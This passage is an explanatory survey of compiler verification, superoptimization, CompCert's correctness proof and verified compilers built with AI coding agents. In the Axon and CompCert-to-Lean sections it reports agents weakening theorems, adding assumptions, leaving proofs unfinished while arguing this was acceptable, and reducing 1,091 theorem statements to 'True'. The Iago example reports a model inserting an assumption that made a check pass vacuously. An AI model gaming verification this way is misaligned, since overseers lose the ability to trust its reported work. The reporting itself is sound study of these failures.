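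It also helps if the two programs have a similar structure. The method of Pnueli and colleagues worked when each pass of a loop in the source matched one pass in the output, and Necula's required every branch in the output to correspond to one in the source. Checking after each stage of compilation keeps the differences small, and if every stage is a refinement, so is the whole compilation. Two different algorithms may not be similar in this way. Insertion sort puts one item at a time into its place, while merge sort combines sorted lists. Both end with the same sorted list of numbers, but no simple equation relates their variables along the way. A proof that they are equivalent has to use the definition of a sorted list, and today's validators do not find such proofs by themselves.

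Finally, the checker needs a complete semantics for both programs. LLVM's reference used to be vague about what happens when poison reaches `select`, an instruction that chooses between two values. Lopes and colleagues identified at least five possible rules and found that different parts of the compiler used several of them. As a result, LLVM compiled some real programs incorrectly, and the developers had to agree on a rule before anyone could say which parts were wrong.

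Arm-tv ran into a similar conflict over how to extend a one-bit argument to 32 bits. LLVM's convention differed from ARM's, and two modes of the ARM backend followed different interpretations. Arm-tv reported one mode's behavior as a bug. After some discussion, the developers decided that the reported behavior was correct and changed the other mode and arm-tv to match.

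## How do superoptimizers find faster equivalents?

An ordinary compiler improves programs using rules that its developers wrote by hand, so it misses any improvement that no rule covers. A *superoptimizer* instead takes a short program and searches for its lowest-cost equivalent. It needs a source of candidate programs, an equivalence check, and a *cost model*, a rule that assigns each program a predicted running time or other cost.

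### Trying every program

The name comes from Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987), which describes a tool for the Motorola 68020 processor. Given a short piece of machine code, the tool tries every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on. It stops at the first one that behaves like the original, so the program it finds is the shortest equivalent.

Massalin's main example is the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler used nine instructions, most programmers used eight, and clever ones used six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no conditional jumps, which are slow on some processors. It uses two registers, d0 and d1, and the carry flag, a single bit that records whether the last addition or subtraction carried or borrowed past the register's leftmost bit. At the start, d0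 holds the input x and d1 can hold any value.

| Instruction | Effect | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add d0,d0` | d0 becomes d0 + d0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| `subx d1,d1` | d1 becomes d1 − d1 − carry | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| `negx d0` | d0 becomes 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 |
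| `addx d1,d1` | d1 becomes d1 + d1 + carry | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

The first instruction pushes the sign bit of x into the carry flag. The second subtracts d1 from itself, which removes its old value and leaves −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The third sets the carry to 1 unless x is zero, and the program never uses the number it puts in d0. The last instruction combines d1 and the carry into the answer.

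Massalin's first version compared programs as logical formulas. It tested about 40 programs a second, fast enough to search programs of up to three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on a few inputs, starting with −1,000, 0 and 456 for the sign function, and then on every number from −1,024 to 1,024. Most wrong programs fail on the first or second input, so this version could test 50,000 candidates a second. Massalin checked the programs that passed by hand and never found a wrong one.

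Those tests used only inputs between −1,024 and 1,024, so they missed at least one unusual case. Doubling the most negative 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, leaves 0 in d0, so the third instruction produces a carry only because the second left one. The program still gives the right answer for this input.

Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as programs get longer. Suppose a processor has 10 operations and 2 registers, and each instruction names an operation, a source and a destination. There are then 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible instructions, and 40<sup>n</sup> programs of n instructions.

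| Instructions | Programs | Time at 50,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.03 seconds |
| 4 | 2.6 million | 51 seconds |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 23 hours |
| 8 | 6.6 trillion | 4 years |
| 12 | 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 11 million years |

Massalin's tool nevertheless produced 12-instruction programs in several hours. It could test 900 million candidates in five hours, which is enough to search programs of that length only if fewer than six choices remain for each instruction on average. Massalin reduced the choices by using a small part of the instruction set and by skipping any sequence that contained a part with a known shorter equivalent. GNU's superoptimizer, another exhaustive tool, can in practice handle only about five instructions in most cases.

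### Searching with known equations

Joshi, Nelson and Randall (2001), in *Denali*, avoided wrong candidates altogether. Their tool for the Alpha processor starts from a list of equations that hold for every input, and uses them to work out different ways of calculating the same thing. One of their examples is r × 4 + 1, where r is the value in a register:

1. The program as written needs a multiplication and an addition.
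2. The equation 4 = 2² does not help by itself, because the processor has no instruction for powers.
3. It does, however, allow Denali to apply another equation, which says that k × 2<sup>n</sup> equals k shifted left by n. A shift and an addition are now enough.
4. The Alpha also has an instruction, `s4addl`, that calculates k × 4 + n. With that equation, one instruction does the whole job.

A tool that replaced the multiplication with a shift at step 3 might miss step 4, because the last equation applies to a multiplication by 4. Denali avoids this by keeping every version in a graph of equal expressions. Equality saturation, a later technique, does the same.

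A solver then looks for a way to calculate the result within, say, eight clock cycles. Denali next tries four cycles if the solver succeeds, or 16 if it fails. The search ends with a program and a proof that no program built from these expressions would be faster, given the timings in Denali's model. Denali took about 25 seconds to find a five-cycle program that reverses the order of four bytes.

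If the equations are correct, every program Denali produces is correct too. But an expert has to supply the equations, and Denali can find only programs that can be derived from them.

### Making random changes

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up the guarantee of finding the best program in order to search much longer ones. Their tool, STOKE, makes random changes to code for 64-bit x86 processors. It changes an operation or one of its operands, swaps two instructions, or replaces or deletes an instruction. Each candidate R has a cost:

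cost(R) = eq(R) + perf(R)

The first term measures how far R is from being correct, and is 0 if R is equivalent to the original. The second estimates R's running time by adding up the average times of its instructions.

To calculate eq, STOKE runs the candidate on 32 test inputs and counts the wrong output bits. A nearly correct program therefore gets a lower eq than one that is mostly wrong, which guides the search toward correct programs. STOKE uses a solver to check whether the candidate is equivalent to the original program only if the candidate passes every test. If they are not equivalent, the solver's counterexample becomes another test. The order matters because STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests a second but fewer than 100 solver checks.

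STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and sometimes one that raises it. The probability of accepting a change is

min(1, e<sup>−β(new cost − old cost)</sup>)

with β set to 0.1. It accepts a change that adds 10 to the cost 37% of the time, and one that adds 50 less than 1% of the time. Without these steps in the wrong direction, the search would get stuck at the first program that no single change could improve.

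The best-known result is for the OpenSSL library's Montgomery multiplication, a calculation used in encryption. GCC's fully optimized version performs four 64-bit multiplications and combines the results. STOKE found an 11-instruction version that uses a single hardware instruction for the whole 128-bit product. It was 1.6 times as fast as GCC's version and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version.

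No series of small improvements leads from GCC's algorithm to STOKE's. The search would have to build the new code beside the old, making the program slower with each addition, and delete the old code only at the end. STOKE therefore starts from random instructions and searches for any correct program, ignoring speed. It then makes the correct programs faster.

This search works only if partly correct programs get partly correct answers. Schkufza and colleagues give a counterexample, rounding a number up to the next power of two. The right answer always has exactly one bit set to 1, so a program that always returns 0 is wrong by one bit on each test. Its error score is very low, but it contains nothing the search could build on.

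STOKE also chooses its changes without regard to the kind of program, so it is as likely to try a floating-point instruction as a shift, even in a program that only manipulates bits. Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to superoptimize programs*, trained a model to choose more promising changes. On a collection of short bit-manipulation programs, STOKE's uniform choices reduced the cost function to 54% of its starting value on average, and the learned choices reduced it to 32%.

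### Learning from counterexamples

STOKE adds failed candidates' counterexamples to its tests as a sideline. *Counterexample-guided synthesis* builds the whole search around them:

1. Choose a few inputs and run the old program on them.
2. Propose a candidate that gives the right results on those inputs. If there is none of the allowed size, stop.
3. Check whether the candidate is equivalent to the old program on every input. If so, accept it.
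4. Otherwise, add the input on which it failed and return to step 2.

A solver can carry out both the proposing and the checking. Consider a calculation on eight-bit numbers that Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, use as an example:

((x XOR 173) AND 94) XOR 57

XOR gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. Suppose we want a faster version of the form (x AND a) XOR b. There are 65,536 possible pairs of a and b. If the first test input is 0, for which the old program gives 53, then b has to be 53 but a can be anything. The solver might return a = 0. The check then finds a counterexample, such as x = 255, where the old program gives 107 and the candidate gives 53. With both inputs as tests, a has to be 94. The solver returns (x AND 94) XOR 53, and the next check finds no difference. Two inputs were enough to narrow the 65,536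 pairs to one, though a less informative counterexample would have meant more rounds.

Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM's internal language, uses this method. Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues explain in *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (2017) that the solver determines both the constants and which instruction's result feeds into which. Souper first looks for a replacement that needs no new instructions, then for one that needs a single new instruction, and so on, so the first replacements it finds take little computation.

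In one example, a function computes the remainder when a is divided by 4. It adds 3 to a if the remainder is 0, 2 if it is 1, and 1 if it is 2, then returns the last two bits of the result. Souper found that the function always returns 3 and replaced the whole calculation with that number.

Sasnauskas and colleagues extracted 15,846 different fragments from major components of Windows and found more efficient versions of 935. Microsoft's compiler already made many of these improvements, but the team added 40 new ones to it by hand. They also used Souper to optimize the Clang compiler itself. The resulting program was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower, and they did not know why it was slower.

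The search is still slow. *Iago* (Mukherjee and Regehr, 2025) reports that Souper takes about 24 hours on 128 processor cores to optimize the 54,000 lines of SQLite. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent version of Souper on 5,000 fragments of real programs. Souper averaged 37 seconds per fragment when allowed one new instruction, 144 seconds when allowed up to two, and 184 seconds when allowed up to three. The last figure would have been higher without a 20-minute limit, which cut off the search for 616 fragments.

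Much of this time goes into solver checks on candidates that turn out to be wrong. *PrediPrune* (Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to recognize such candidates and discard them before they reach the solver. Combined with an earlier filter, the network reduced compilation time by 51% compared with plain Souper and by 12% compared with the earlier filter alone. If the network wrongly discards a good candidate, the program misses an optimization but stays correct.

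### Language models as proposers

LPO, the tool built by Xu and colleagues, extracts short loop-free fragments from programs that LLVM has already optimized and prompts a language model for a better version of each. LLVM's optimizer checks the syntax of the answer and tidies it up. LPO then discards candidates that don't look useful, for instance because they have more instructions and a longer predicted running time. Alive2 checks the rest for refinement. If the syntax is wrong or Alive2 finds a counterexample, LPO sends the error back to the model, which gets one more try.

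Xu and colleagues tested LPO on 25 missed optimizations reported to LLVM's developers after the models' training data ended. LPO found 22 of them, Souper found 15, and Minotaur, a superoptimizer designed for vector instructions, found 3. LPO's total combines the results of six models with five runs each. The best single model found 21 over its five runs and averaged 15.6 per run, which is close to Souper's total across all its settings. LPO's main advantage was that it could handle memory access, floating-point numbers and vectors, which Souper does not support. The models all dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

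In eleven months of occasional use, LPO also found 62 optimizations that LLVM was missing. LLVM's developers had confirmed 28 of these and fixed another 13 by the time the paper appeared. One code fragment took the larger of a number and 1, doubled it, and then took the larger of the result and 16. The first step is unnecessary because 0 and 1 both end up as 16 without it. Neither Souper nor Minotaur found this improvement.

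Xu and colleagues measured several of the fixes on standard benchmark programs and found speed differences of at most 2%, too small to distinguish reliably from noise. LLVM's developers have been improving it for decades, so a few more local improvements make little difference.

It is unclear how much counterexamples help language models. With feedback, LPO's best model found an average of 15.6 of the 25 optimizations per run, compared with 10.4 without it. But this feedback included syntax errors, which may account for much of the gain. Mukherjee and Regehr, who built a similar tool called Iago, found that counterexamples did not help their models and that simply asking again worked better. The most effective method was to keep the structure of a wrong answer, blank out its constants, and have a solver fill them in by counterexample-guided synthesis. Iago found 7.4% fewer optimizations than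 Souper, but 35.7% of those it found were new.

### From single finds to reusable rules

An optimization that works only for the constants 173, 94 and 57 is of little use to a compiler. Its developers want a rule that covers many programs. For the example above, the general rule is

((x XOR C₁) AND C₂) XOR C₃ → (x AND C₂) XOR C₄, where C₄ = (C₁ AND C₂) XOR C₃

With eight-bit constants, this covers almost 17 million cases instead of one.

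Hydra, a tool based on Souper, searches for such rules by enumerating possible conditions and formulas. It handles only integers, and it stops at the first valid rule, which may be narrower than necessary. For example, if a constant is 32 and the program uses 32-bit numbers, Hydra may treat the constant as the width and produce a rule that holds only when the two match.

Liao and colleagues built LPG, in which a language model proposes the general rule. It first replaces the constants with symbols, then replaces parts of the expression with arbitrary values, weakens the conditions, and extends the rule to other widths. Alive2 checks the proposals, and a separate tool estimates whether they would save time. LPG generalized 74 of 81 integer optimizations, while Hydra generalized 35. When floating-point and memory optimizations are included, LPG generalized 90 of 102.

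Once a tool has a rule, applying it is much faster than searching again. *EPSO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules to optimize BPF bytecode, the language of small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The kernel rejects programs that are too long or that it cannot verify as safe, so EPSO checks each candidate for safety as well as equivalence.

EPSO runs its compute-intensive search in advance. It abandons a partial program when too few instructions remain to finish it, for instance when three registers still have to change and only two instructions are left. The search produced 795 rules, which EPSO then applied to real programs by pattern matching. The optimized programs were 24% shorter on average than Clang's versions, and some network programs ran 6.6% faster on average.

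### Why the proposer can be unreliable

Superoptimizers find candidates by exhaustive search, random changes, solvers and language models. A sound check of equivalence or refinement gives the same guarantee however a candidate was found. Xu and colleagues say the key insight behind LPO is that a language model can be useful despite its mistakes if something else rigorously checks its answers.

This means that in a self-improving system, the part that proposes changes does not have to be trustworthy. The system could even replace its proposer with one it doesn't fully understand. A bad proposer would waste time and miss improvements, but a sound proof check would still reject any wrong program it proposed.

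The checker has to be more reliable than one that only checks the work of careful programmers, because a search may give it billions of wrong candidates. If it accepted one wrong program in a million, the six-instruction search in the table above would produce about 4,000 false matches. Such errors do occur. Sasnauskas and colleagues traced one misbehaving program to a wrong answer from Z3, the solver Souper was using, and LPO's search exposed a bug in Alive2.

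The proposer must also not control what the checker is asked to prove. Mukherjee and Regehr describe a case where a language model proposed replacing the test (x AND NOT y) = 0 with the test x = y. These are not equivalent, since the first is also true when x is 0 and y is 1. But the model's answer added the assumption that x equals y, which makes both tests always true. The answer had correct syntax and passed the check but was useless for the original program, where x and y can differ.

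## How can a whole compiler be proved correct?

Validators and superoptimizers have to check every program they change. A *verified compiler* instead has a machine-checked proof that its output preserves the behavior of every program it compiles, so nobody has to check each output. The best-known example is CompCert, which Xavier Leroy began developing at INRIA, a French research institute, about twenty years ago. It compiles almost all of C to machine code for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors.

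### A compiler for arithmetic expressions

The first compiler proof appeared in 1967 and concerned arithmetic expressions, as the CompCert manual notes. A proof of this kind is short enough to give in full. Suppose that an expression is a number, a variable, or the sum of two expressions. The target machine keeps its numbers in a stack and works only at the top of it. It has three instructions:

- `push n` puts the number n on top.
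- `load x` puts the current value of the variable x on top.
- `add` removes the top two numbers and puts their sum on top.

The compiler has one rule for each kind of expression:

compile(n) = `push n`
compile(x) = `load x`
compile(a + b) = compile(a), then compile(b), then `add`

For x + (2 + y), where x is 5 and y is 4, the compiled code runs like this:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
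|---|---|
| `load x` | 5 |
| `push 2` | 5, 2 |
| `load y` | 5, 2, 4 |
| `add` | 5, 6 |
| `add` | 11 |

The theorem is that for every expression e and every stack s, running compile(e) leaves s as it was, with the value of e on top. For numbers and variables, this follows directly from the definitions of `push` and `load`. For a + b, we may assume that the theorem holds for the smaller expressions a and b:

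1. The code for a starts with the stack s. By assumption, it leaves s with the value of a on top.
2. The code for b starts with that stack. By assumption, it leaves s, then the value of a, then the value of b.
3. `add` replaces the two values with their sum, which is the value of a + b.

By induction, the theorem holds for expressions of any size. Step 2 needs the theorem to cover every stack, not just the empty one the machine starts with, because the value of a is already on the stack when the code for b begins. Much of the work in larger proofs also goes into finding a statement general enough for the induction to succeed.

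### From C to assembly in small steps

CompCert's proof handles expressions in much the same way, but it must also cover pointers, function calls and programs that never stop. CompCert translates C through eight intermediate languages to keep each proof manageable.

| Language | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Clight | Expressions no longer have side effects |
| C#minor | Integers, pointers and floating-point numbers have separate operators |
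| Cminor | Variables whose addresses the program uses have a place in memory |
| CminorSel | Operations match those of the processor |
| RTL | The code is a graph of simple instructions with unlimited temporary variables |
| LTL | Registers and stack slots replace the temporary variables |
| Linear | The graph has become a list with labels and jumps |
| Mach | Each function's stack memory has a fixed layout |

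The last step produces Asm, an abstract form of assembly language. Most of the optimizations work on RTL. CompCert's *Module Compiler*, the file that assembles the whole proof, lists 21 *passes* (separate translations or optimizations). Each pass has its own proof, and together the proofs imply that the whole chain preserves behavior.

Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes its compilation methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s. The compiler uses an unusually large number of languages because Leroy found it easier to define a new one for each small variation than to reason about subsets of a few larger ones. Many translations that textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly hard to prove correct.

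### The semantic preservation theorem

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, defines a program's behavior using a *trace*, a list of its calls to external functions. Each entry records the function's name, the values the program passed to it and the value it returned. A program that reads 5 and prints 10 might have the trace

read() → 5, print(10) → 0

If the program stops, its behavior consists of the trace and an exit code. If it runs forever, its behavior is just the trace, which may be finite or infinite. An endless loop that does nothing has an empty trace. A program can also "go wrong", which is CompCert's term for running into undefined behavior.

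Let S be a source program and C the compiled code. In simplified form, the theorem is:

if compile(S) = OK(C) and S cannot go wrong, then every behavior of C is a behavior of S

The theorem's first condition is that compilation succeeds. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so developers need tests to show that their compiler accepts the programs people want to compile.

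The second condition excludes undefined behavior, which a compiler may remove, for instance by deleting a division by zero whose result S never uses. The full theorem also guarantees that C preserves whatever S did before going wrong. For example, if S prints a line and later goes wrong, C still prints that line.

The proof establishes refinement rather than equivalence because C leaves some choices open. In `f() + g()`, for example, either function may run first, and the compiled code needs to implement only one order.

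Leroy also considers a weaker requirement, that C satisfy a given specification if S does. If the specification were "print a prime number", a compiler could turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11. This would permit more optimizations, but changing the specification could mean redoing the proof. CompCert's theorem doesn't need a specification for each program, and it implies the weaker result for every specification of observable behavior, so anything a programmer proves about all observable behaviors of S holds for C too.

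### Following the source program

The theorem starts with a behavior of C and concludes that S has it too. The opposite direction is easier to prove because one step of S often becomes several instructions, and a proof that followed C would have to deal with every point at which C is partway through a step of S.

CompCert's proofs therefore use *forward simulation*. They define a simulation relation between the states of S and C and show that whenever S takes a step, C can produce the same events and reach a matching state. This alone does not rule out extra behaviors in C. If S prints 5 and C prints either 5 or 6 at random, C can always match S, but it can also print 6, which S never does.

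The problem disappears if C is *deterministic*, meaning that it can behave in only one way given the same responses from the outside world:

1. S cannot go wrong, so it has some behavior B.
2. By forward simulation, C also has behavior B.
3. C has only one behavior, so that behavior is B, which S allows.

CompCert's assembly language is deterministic in this sense, so the proof can combine the forward simulations for all the passes and convert the result to a backward simulation once, at the end. A separate step fixes one order of evaluation for C expressions and shows that the semantics of C allows it.

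Forward simulation has another gap. An optimizer may delete instructions that do nothing, so the proof has to allow S to take a step while C takes none. Suppose S enters an endless empty loop, followed by an instruction to print 1. A faulty compiler deletes the loop, so C prints 1. C can match each step of the loop by taking no step, and the two states remain related. S never reaches the print instruction, so the proof never has to cover it. The simulation appears to succeed even though only C prints 1.

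To prevent this, the proof assigns a *measure*, such as a non-negative whole number, to each state of S. The measure must decrease whenever S takes a step and C does not. If the compiler deletes three useless instructions in a row, the measure can fall from 3 to 0. In the endless loop, S returns to an earlier state, whose measure would have to be smaller than itself. This is impossible, so the faulty proof fails.

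### An unproved algorithm with a proved checker

Some parts of a compiler are much easier to check than to prove correct. One is *register allocation*, which decides where to keep each temporary variable. A processor has only a few registers, so variables have to share them. Any that do not fit go into slower stack memory. Take this code:

```
a = x + 1
b = x * 2
c = a + b
return c
```

The value of a must be kept for the third line while the second line uses x, so x and a need different registers. So do a and b, because the third line uses both. The variable b can reuse x's register, and c can use it after that, so two registers are enough for the four variables.

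Compilers represent such conflicts as a graph, with a line between any two variables that must not share a place. Allocating registers then means coloring the graph so that connected variables have different colors. Finding the best coloring is hard in general, so compilers use rules of thumb that are difficult to prove correct.

CompCert originally ran an unproved coloring program and checked its output with a short program that Leroy had proved correct. The checker tested that conflicting variables had different places, that no variable was in a register it had to avoid, and that integers and floating-point numbers were in the right kinds of register. If the coloring program had put a and b in the same register, the checker would have stopped the compilation.

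The rest of the proof shows that a coloring with these properties preserves behavior. The simulation relation requires a variable in the old program to match its register in the new one only if the program may still use the variable's value. It can't require this of every variable, because after the second line x's register contains b.

A *verified validator*, unlike the validators for LLVM and GCC in the earlier section, has been proved never to accept a wrong translation. Combining one with an unproved optimizer generally gives a verified compiler, because the compiler outputs only code that the validator has accepted.

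### Size, speed and testing

The 2009 version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. Of those lines, 14% were the compiler, 10% were the semantics, and 76% were proof.

On a small set of test programs, CompCert's code was 12% slower than that of GCC 4.0.1 at optimization level 2. The gap is wider today. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared CompCert 3.17 with GCC 15.2 at the same level. On 29 small programs, GCC's code took about 20% less time on average. On six larger programs, it took from 1% less time for the SQLite database to 54% less for a particle simulation, though they measured each only once. CompCert's manual attributes some of its slower results to missing loop optimizations.

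The best independent evidence of CompCert's correctness comes from Csmith, a tool by Xuejun Yang and colleagues that generates random C programs. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. They spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert. By early 2011, Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in the development version. They found no errors in CompCert's optimizing stages, although they found some in those of every other compiler.

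An earlier version of CompCert had failed some of the tests. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) describes six wrong-code bugs in the unverified front end, which prepares the source text for the verified part. One involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true because the right side is 0 or 1. CompCert compared the two sides as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the result false. Leroy later extended the verified part to include such conversions. According to the manual, the proof now covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimizations.

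The German company AbsInt sells CompCert, and the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen adopted it for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants.

### Axon, a verified compiler written by an AI agent

*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote in Lean in 34 days, with one person supervising. Axon compiles a simple language inspired by Fortran, with numbers, true-or-false values, one-dimensional arrays, conditionals and loops, but no user-defined functions.

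Claude Code proved two translations correct for all programs, one from the source program to simple instructions and one from those instructions to ARM assembly. The optimizations in between have no such proof, but each produces a *certificate* every time it runs. The certificate lists which points in the old and new programs correspond, which values are equal at those points, and which path through the old program matches each step of the new one. It supplies the simulation relation that Necula's validator had to infer. Axon's certificate checker is about 1,000 lines long, and its correctness proof is more than 4,500 lines.

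If the checker rejects a certificate, Axon discards that optimization and continues with the previous version of the program. This allowed Claude Code to prove that Axon produces assembly code for every well-formed program, which CompCert's theorem does not guarantee.

Even an incorrect optimization can be useful in this design. An early version of one optimization assumed that if a loop sets a variable to a constant, the variable has that value throughout the loop. This is false if the loop sets the variable to 3 in one place and 4 in another. The checker rejected the optimization for such loops but accepted it for others.

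Of Axon's 38,188 lines of Lean, 30,997 state and prove theorems. The agent spent the vast majority of its working time looking for proofs. When a proof was difficult, it sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions or left part of the proof unfinished, and argued that this was acceptable. Lean would accept a complete proof of a weakened theorem, so the supervisor still had to pay attention to what the agent was proving.

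The 34 days are not directly comparable with CompCert's three person-years, because C is much more complicated than Axon's language and, as Rinard notes, the model had almost certainly seen earlier verified compilers in training. Axon's optimizations made a set of 24 numerical programs about five times faster on average, but the programs still took 2.18 times as long to run as when compiled with GNU's Fortran compiler at optimization level 2. Compiling the slowest of them took 103 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for the GNU compiler.

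Random testing later exposed many errors that Axon's proofs did not cover. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, compared the compiler's formal model of the ARM processor with a real one. Of 8,200 random instruction sequences, 82% revealed a defect in the model or in the unproved code that writes out the assembly text. In one case, the model compared floating-point numbers as if they were integers, which reversed the order of negative numbers. Most of the failures had a few common causes, and after five repairs, another 4,600 sequences revealed no defects.

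### Proving an optimizer or checking each run

Developers of a verified compiler can prove an optimization correct once or check its result every time it runs. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had Claude Code build the same optimizations for Axon both ways and measured the difference.

| Optimization | Agent's time, checked version | Agent's time, proved version | Lines of proof added for proved version |
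|---|---|---|---|
| Remove code that can never run | 18 minutes | 5 hours 58 minutes | 4,348 |
| The same, and remove assignments whose values are never used | 1 hour 5 minutes | 8 hours 11 minutes | 8,158 |
| Replace variables with known constants | 1 hour 10 minutes | 9 hours 40 minutes | 6,131 |

The proved versions took 8 to 20 times as long to develop as the checked ones, not counting the time the agent spent extending the certificate checker and its proof. With that time included, the ratio falls to about four. Later optimizations can also use the extended checker, so the development time it adds per optimization should fall.

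Checking takes extra time whenever the compiler runs. For these simple optimizations, checking took much longer than the optimization itself, and on small programs the proved versions were faster overall. But on the largest program, the proved version of constant replacement took almost ten times as long as the checked version, even with checking included. The agent had chosen slower algorithms to make the proofs easier, such as going through the entire program repeatedly.

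The difference is greatest when somebody changes an optimization. Claude Code suggested a new rule for deciding which variables Axon should keep in registers, and implemented it within minutes. The rule made some programs up to 1.85 times faster and required no new proof, because the checker was unchanged. But when Claude Code replaced a slow algorithm in a proved optimization, it also had to revise the proof.

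A checked optimization can still lead to proof work if the checker is too strict. Rinard tested Axon's optimizations in three rounds, each with a different kind of random program. The first round led to 13 repairs. Six changed only an optimization and cost about $5 each in model usage on average. The other seven changed the checker to accept more valid certificates, which required updating its proof, and averaged about $16 each. The later two rounds led to one more repair, also to the checker.

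Proof therefore suits simple optimizations that rarely change, while checking suits complicated ones that developers want to keep adjusting. Register allocation is a good candidate for checking in both Axon and CompCert. It was Axon's most complex optimization, and checking took up less than 2% of its running time.

### Agents working on existing compilers

AI agents have also sped up proofs for older verified compilers. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude Code to prove the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own programming language. The work took about 96 hours and produced 7,800 lines. Human experts had spent several months on a closely related pass, though the agent could use their proof as a template.

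Wang and colleagues moved CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing many agents in parallel. The agents first translated the definitions and theorems, then rebuilt the proofs. A review between these stages found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove. The builds had not exposed the problem. If the review had missed it, Lean would have accepted proofs of these statements that established nothing about the compiler.

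Wang and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to make the Lean compiler produce faster code. The 29 small programs ran in 11.7% less time than when compiled with the original CompCert. A separate attempt on the Rocq version gained 2.3%, but one attempt on each version isn't enough to tell whether Lean caused the difference.

Astra added three optimizations and their proofs while preserving CompCert's overall theorem. One was loop unrolling, which copies the body of a loop so that the compiler can optimize several iterations together. Astra proved the copying correct for any choice of what to copy, so developers can adjust the selection rules without changing the proof or checking a certificate on each run.

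## What became of the plan to improve programs by correct rewrites?

The compilers in the last section make a program faster but mostly keep its algorithm. In the 1970s, some computer scientists had a more ambitious plan, called *transformational programming*. A programmer would first write an obviously correct program, even if it was slow, and then rewrite it in small steps until it was fast. Each step would apply a rule that preserves the program's results, so the final version would need no separate proof. The software that applied the rules was also a program, so in principle it could improve itself this way.

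### Folding and unfolding

Rod Burstall and John Darlington published the best-known set of rules in 1977. Programs in their system are lists of equations that define functions. Bodik (2006), in *Transformational Synthesis*, lists six rules:

- *Definition* adds an equation for a new function.
- *Instantiation* replaces a variable in an equation with a particular case, such as 0 or n + 1.
- *Unfolding* replaces a call to a function with the function's definition.
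- *Folding* does the reverse. It replaces an expression that matches a definition with a call.
- *Abstraction* names parts of an expression in a "where" clause.
- *Laws* replace an expression with an equal one, as in x + y = y + x.

A standard example calculates the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it:

f(0) = 1
f(1) = 1
f(n + 2) = f(n + 1) + f(n)

This program is slow because the calculations of f(n + 1) and f(n) repeat much of the same work. It needs 2,692,537 calls to find f(30). The derivation of a faster version begins with a function g that returns two neighboring Fibonacci numbers at once:

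| Step | Equation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g(n) = (f(n + 1), f(n)) | Definition |
| 2 | g(0) = (f(1), f(0)) = (1, 1) | Instantiation, then unfolding |
| 3 | g(n + 1) = (f(n + 2), f(n + 1)) | Instantiation |
| 4 | g(n + 1) = (f(n + 1) + f(n), f(n + 1)) | Unfolding |
| 5 | g(n + 1) = (u + v, u) where (u, v) = (f(n + 1), f(n)) | Abstraction |
| 6 | g(n + 1) = (u + v, u) where (u, v) = g(n) | Folding with step 1 |
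| 7 | f(n + 2) = u + v where (u, v) = g(n) | Abstraction and folding in the original equation |

The new program consists of the equations for f(0) and f(1) and the results of steps 2, 6 and 7. Each call to g makes at most one further call, so f(30) now takes 30 calls.

The steps after step 1 are nearly mechanical, but no rule leads to the idea that a function returning a pair would help. Researchers call such a definition a "eureka". In the 1977 prototype, the user had to type it in, along with the laws and the cases to instantiate. *A Survey of Program Transformation* (Madden, 1994) describes eureka steps as notoriously difficult to automate. AI agents can now propose some of them.

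### What folding can lose, and what it cannot reach

Every equation in such a derivation is true but may still be useless as a program. Madden's example is the function id(x) = x, which returns its input. The right side matches the definition of id, so the folding rule allows replacing it with id(x), which gives id(x) = id(x). This equation is true of the original function, but a computer that runs it as a program never stops.

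Zhu (1994), in *How powerful are folding/unfolding transformations*, proved that a program derived by the folding and unfolding rules never gives a wrong answer, but may run forever on an input for which the original stopped. Some systems avoid this by requiring at least as many unfolding steps as folding steps. Improvement theory, developed later, guarantees that the derived program still stops whenever the original did, provided the steps also save work.

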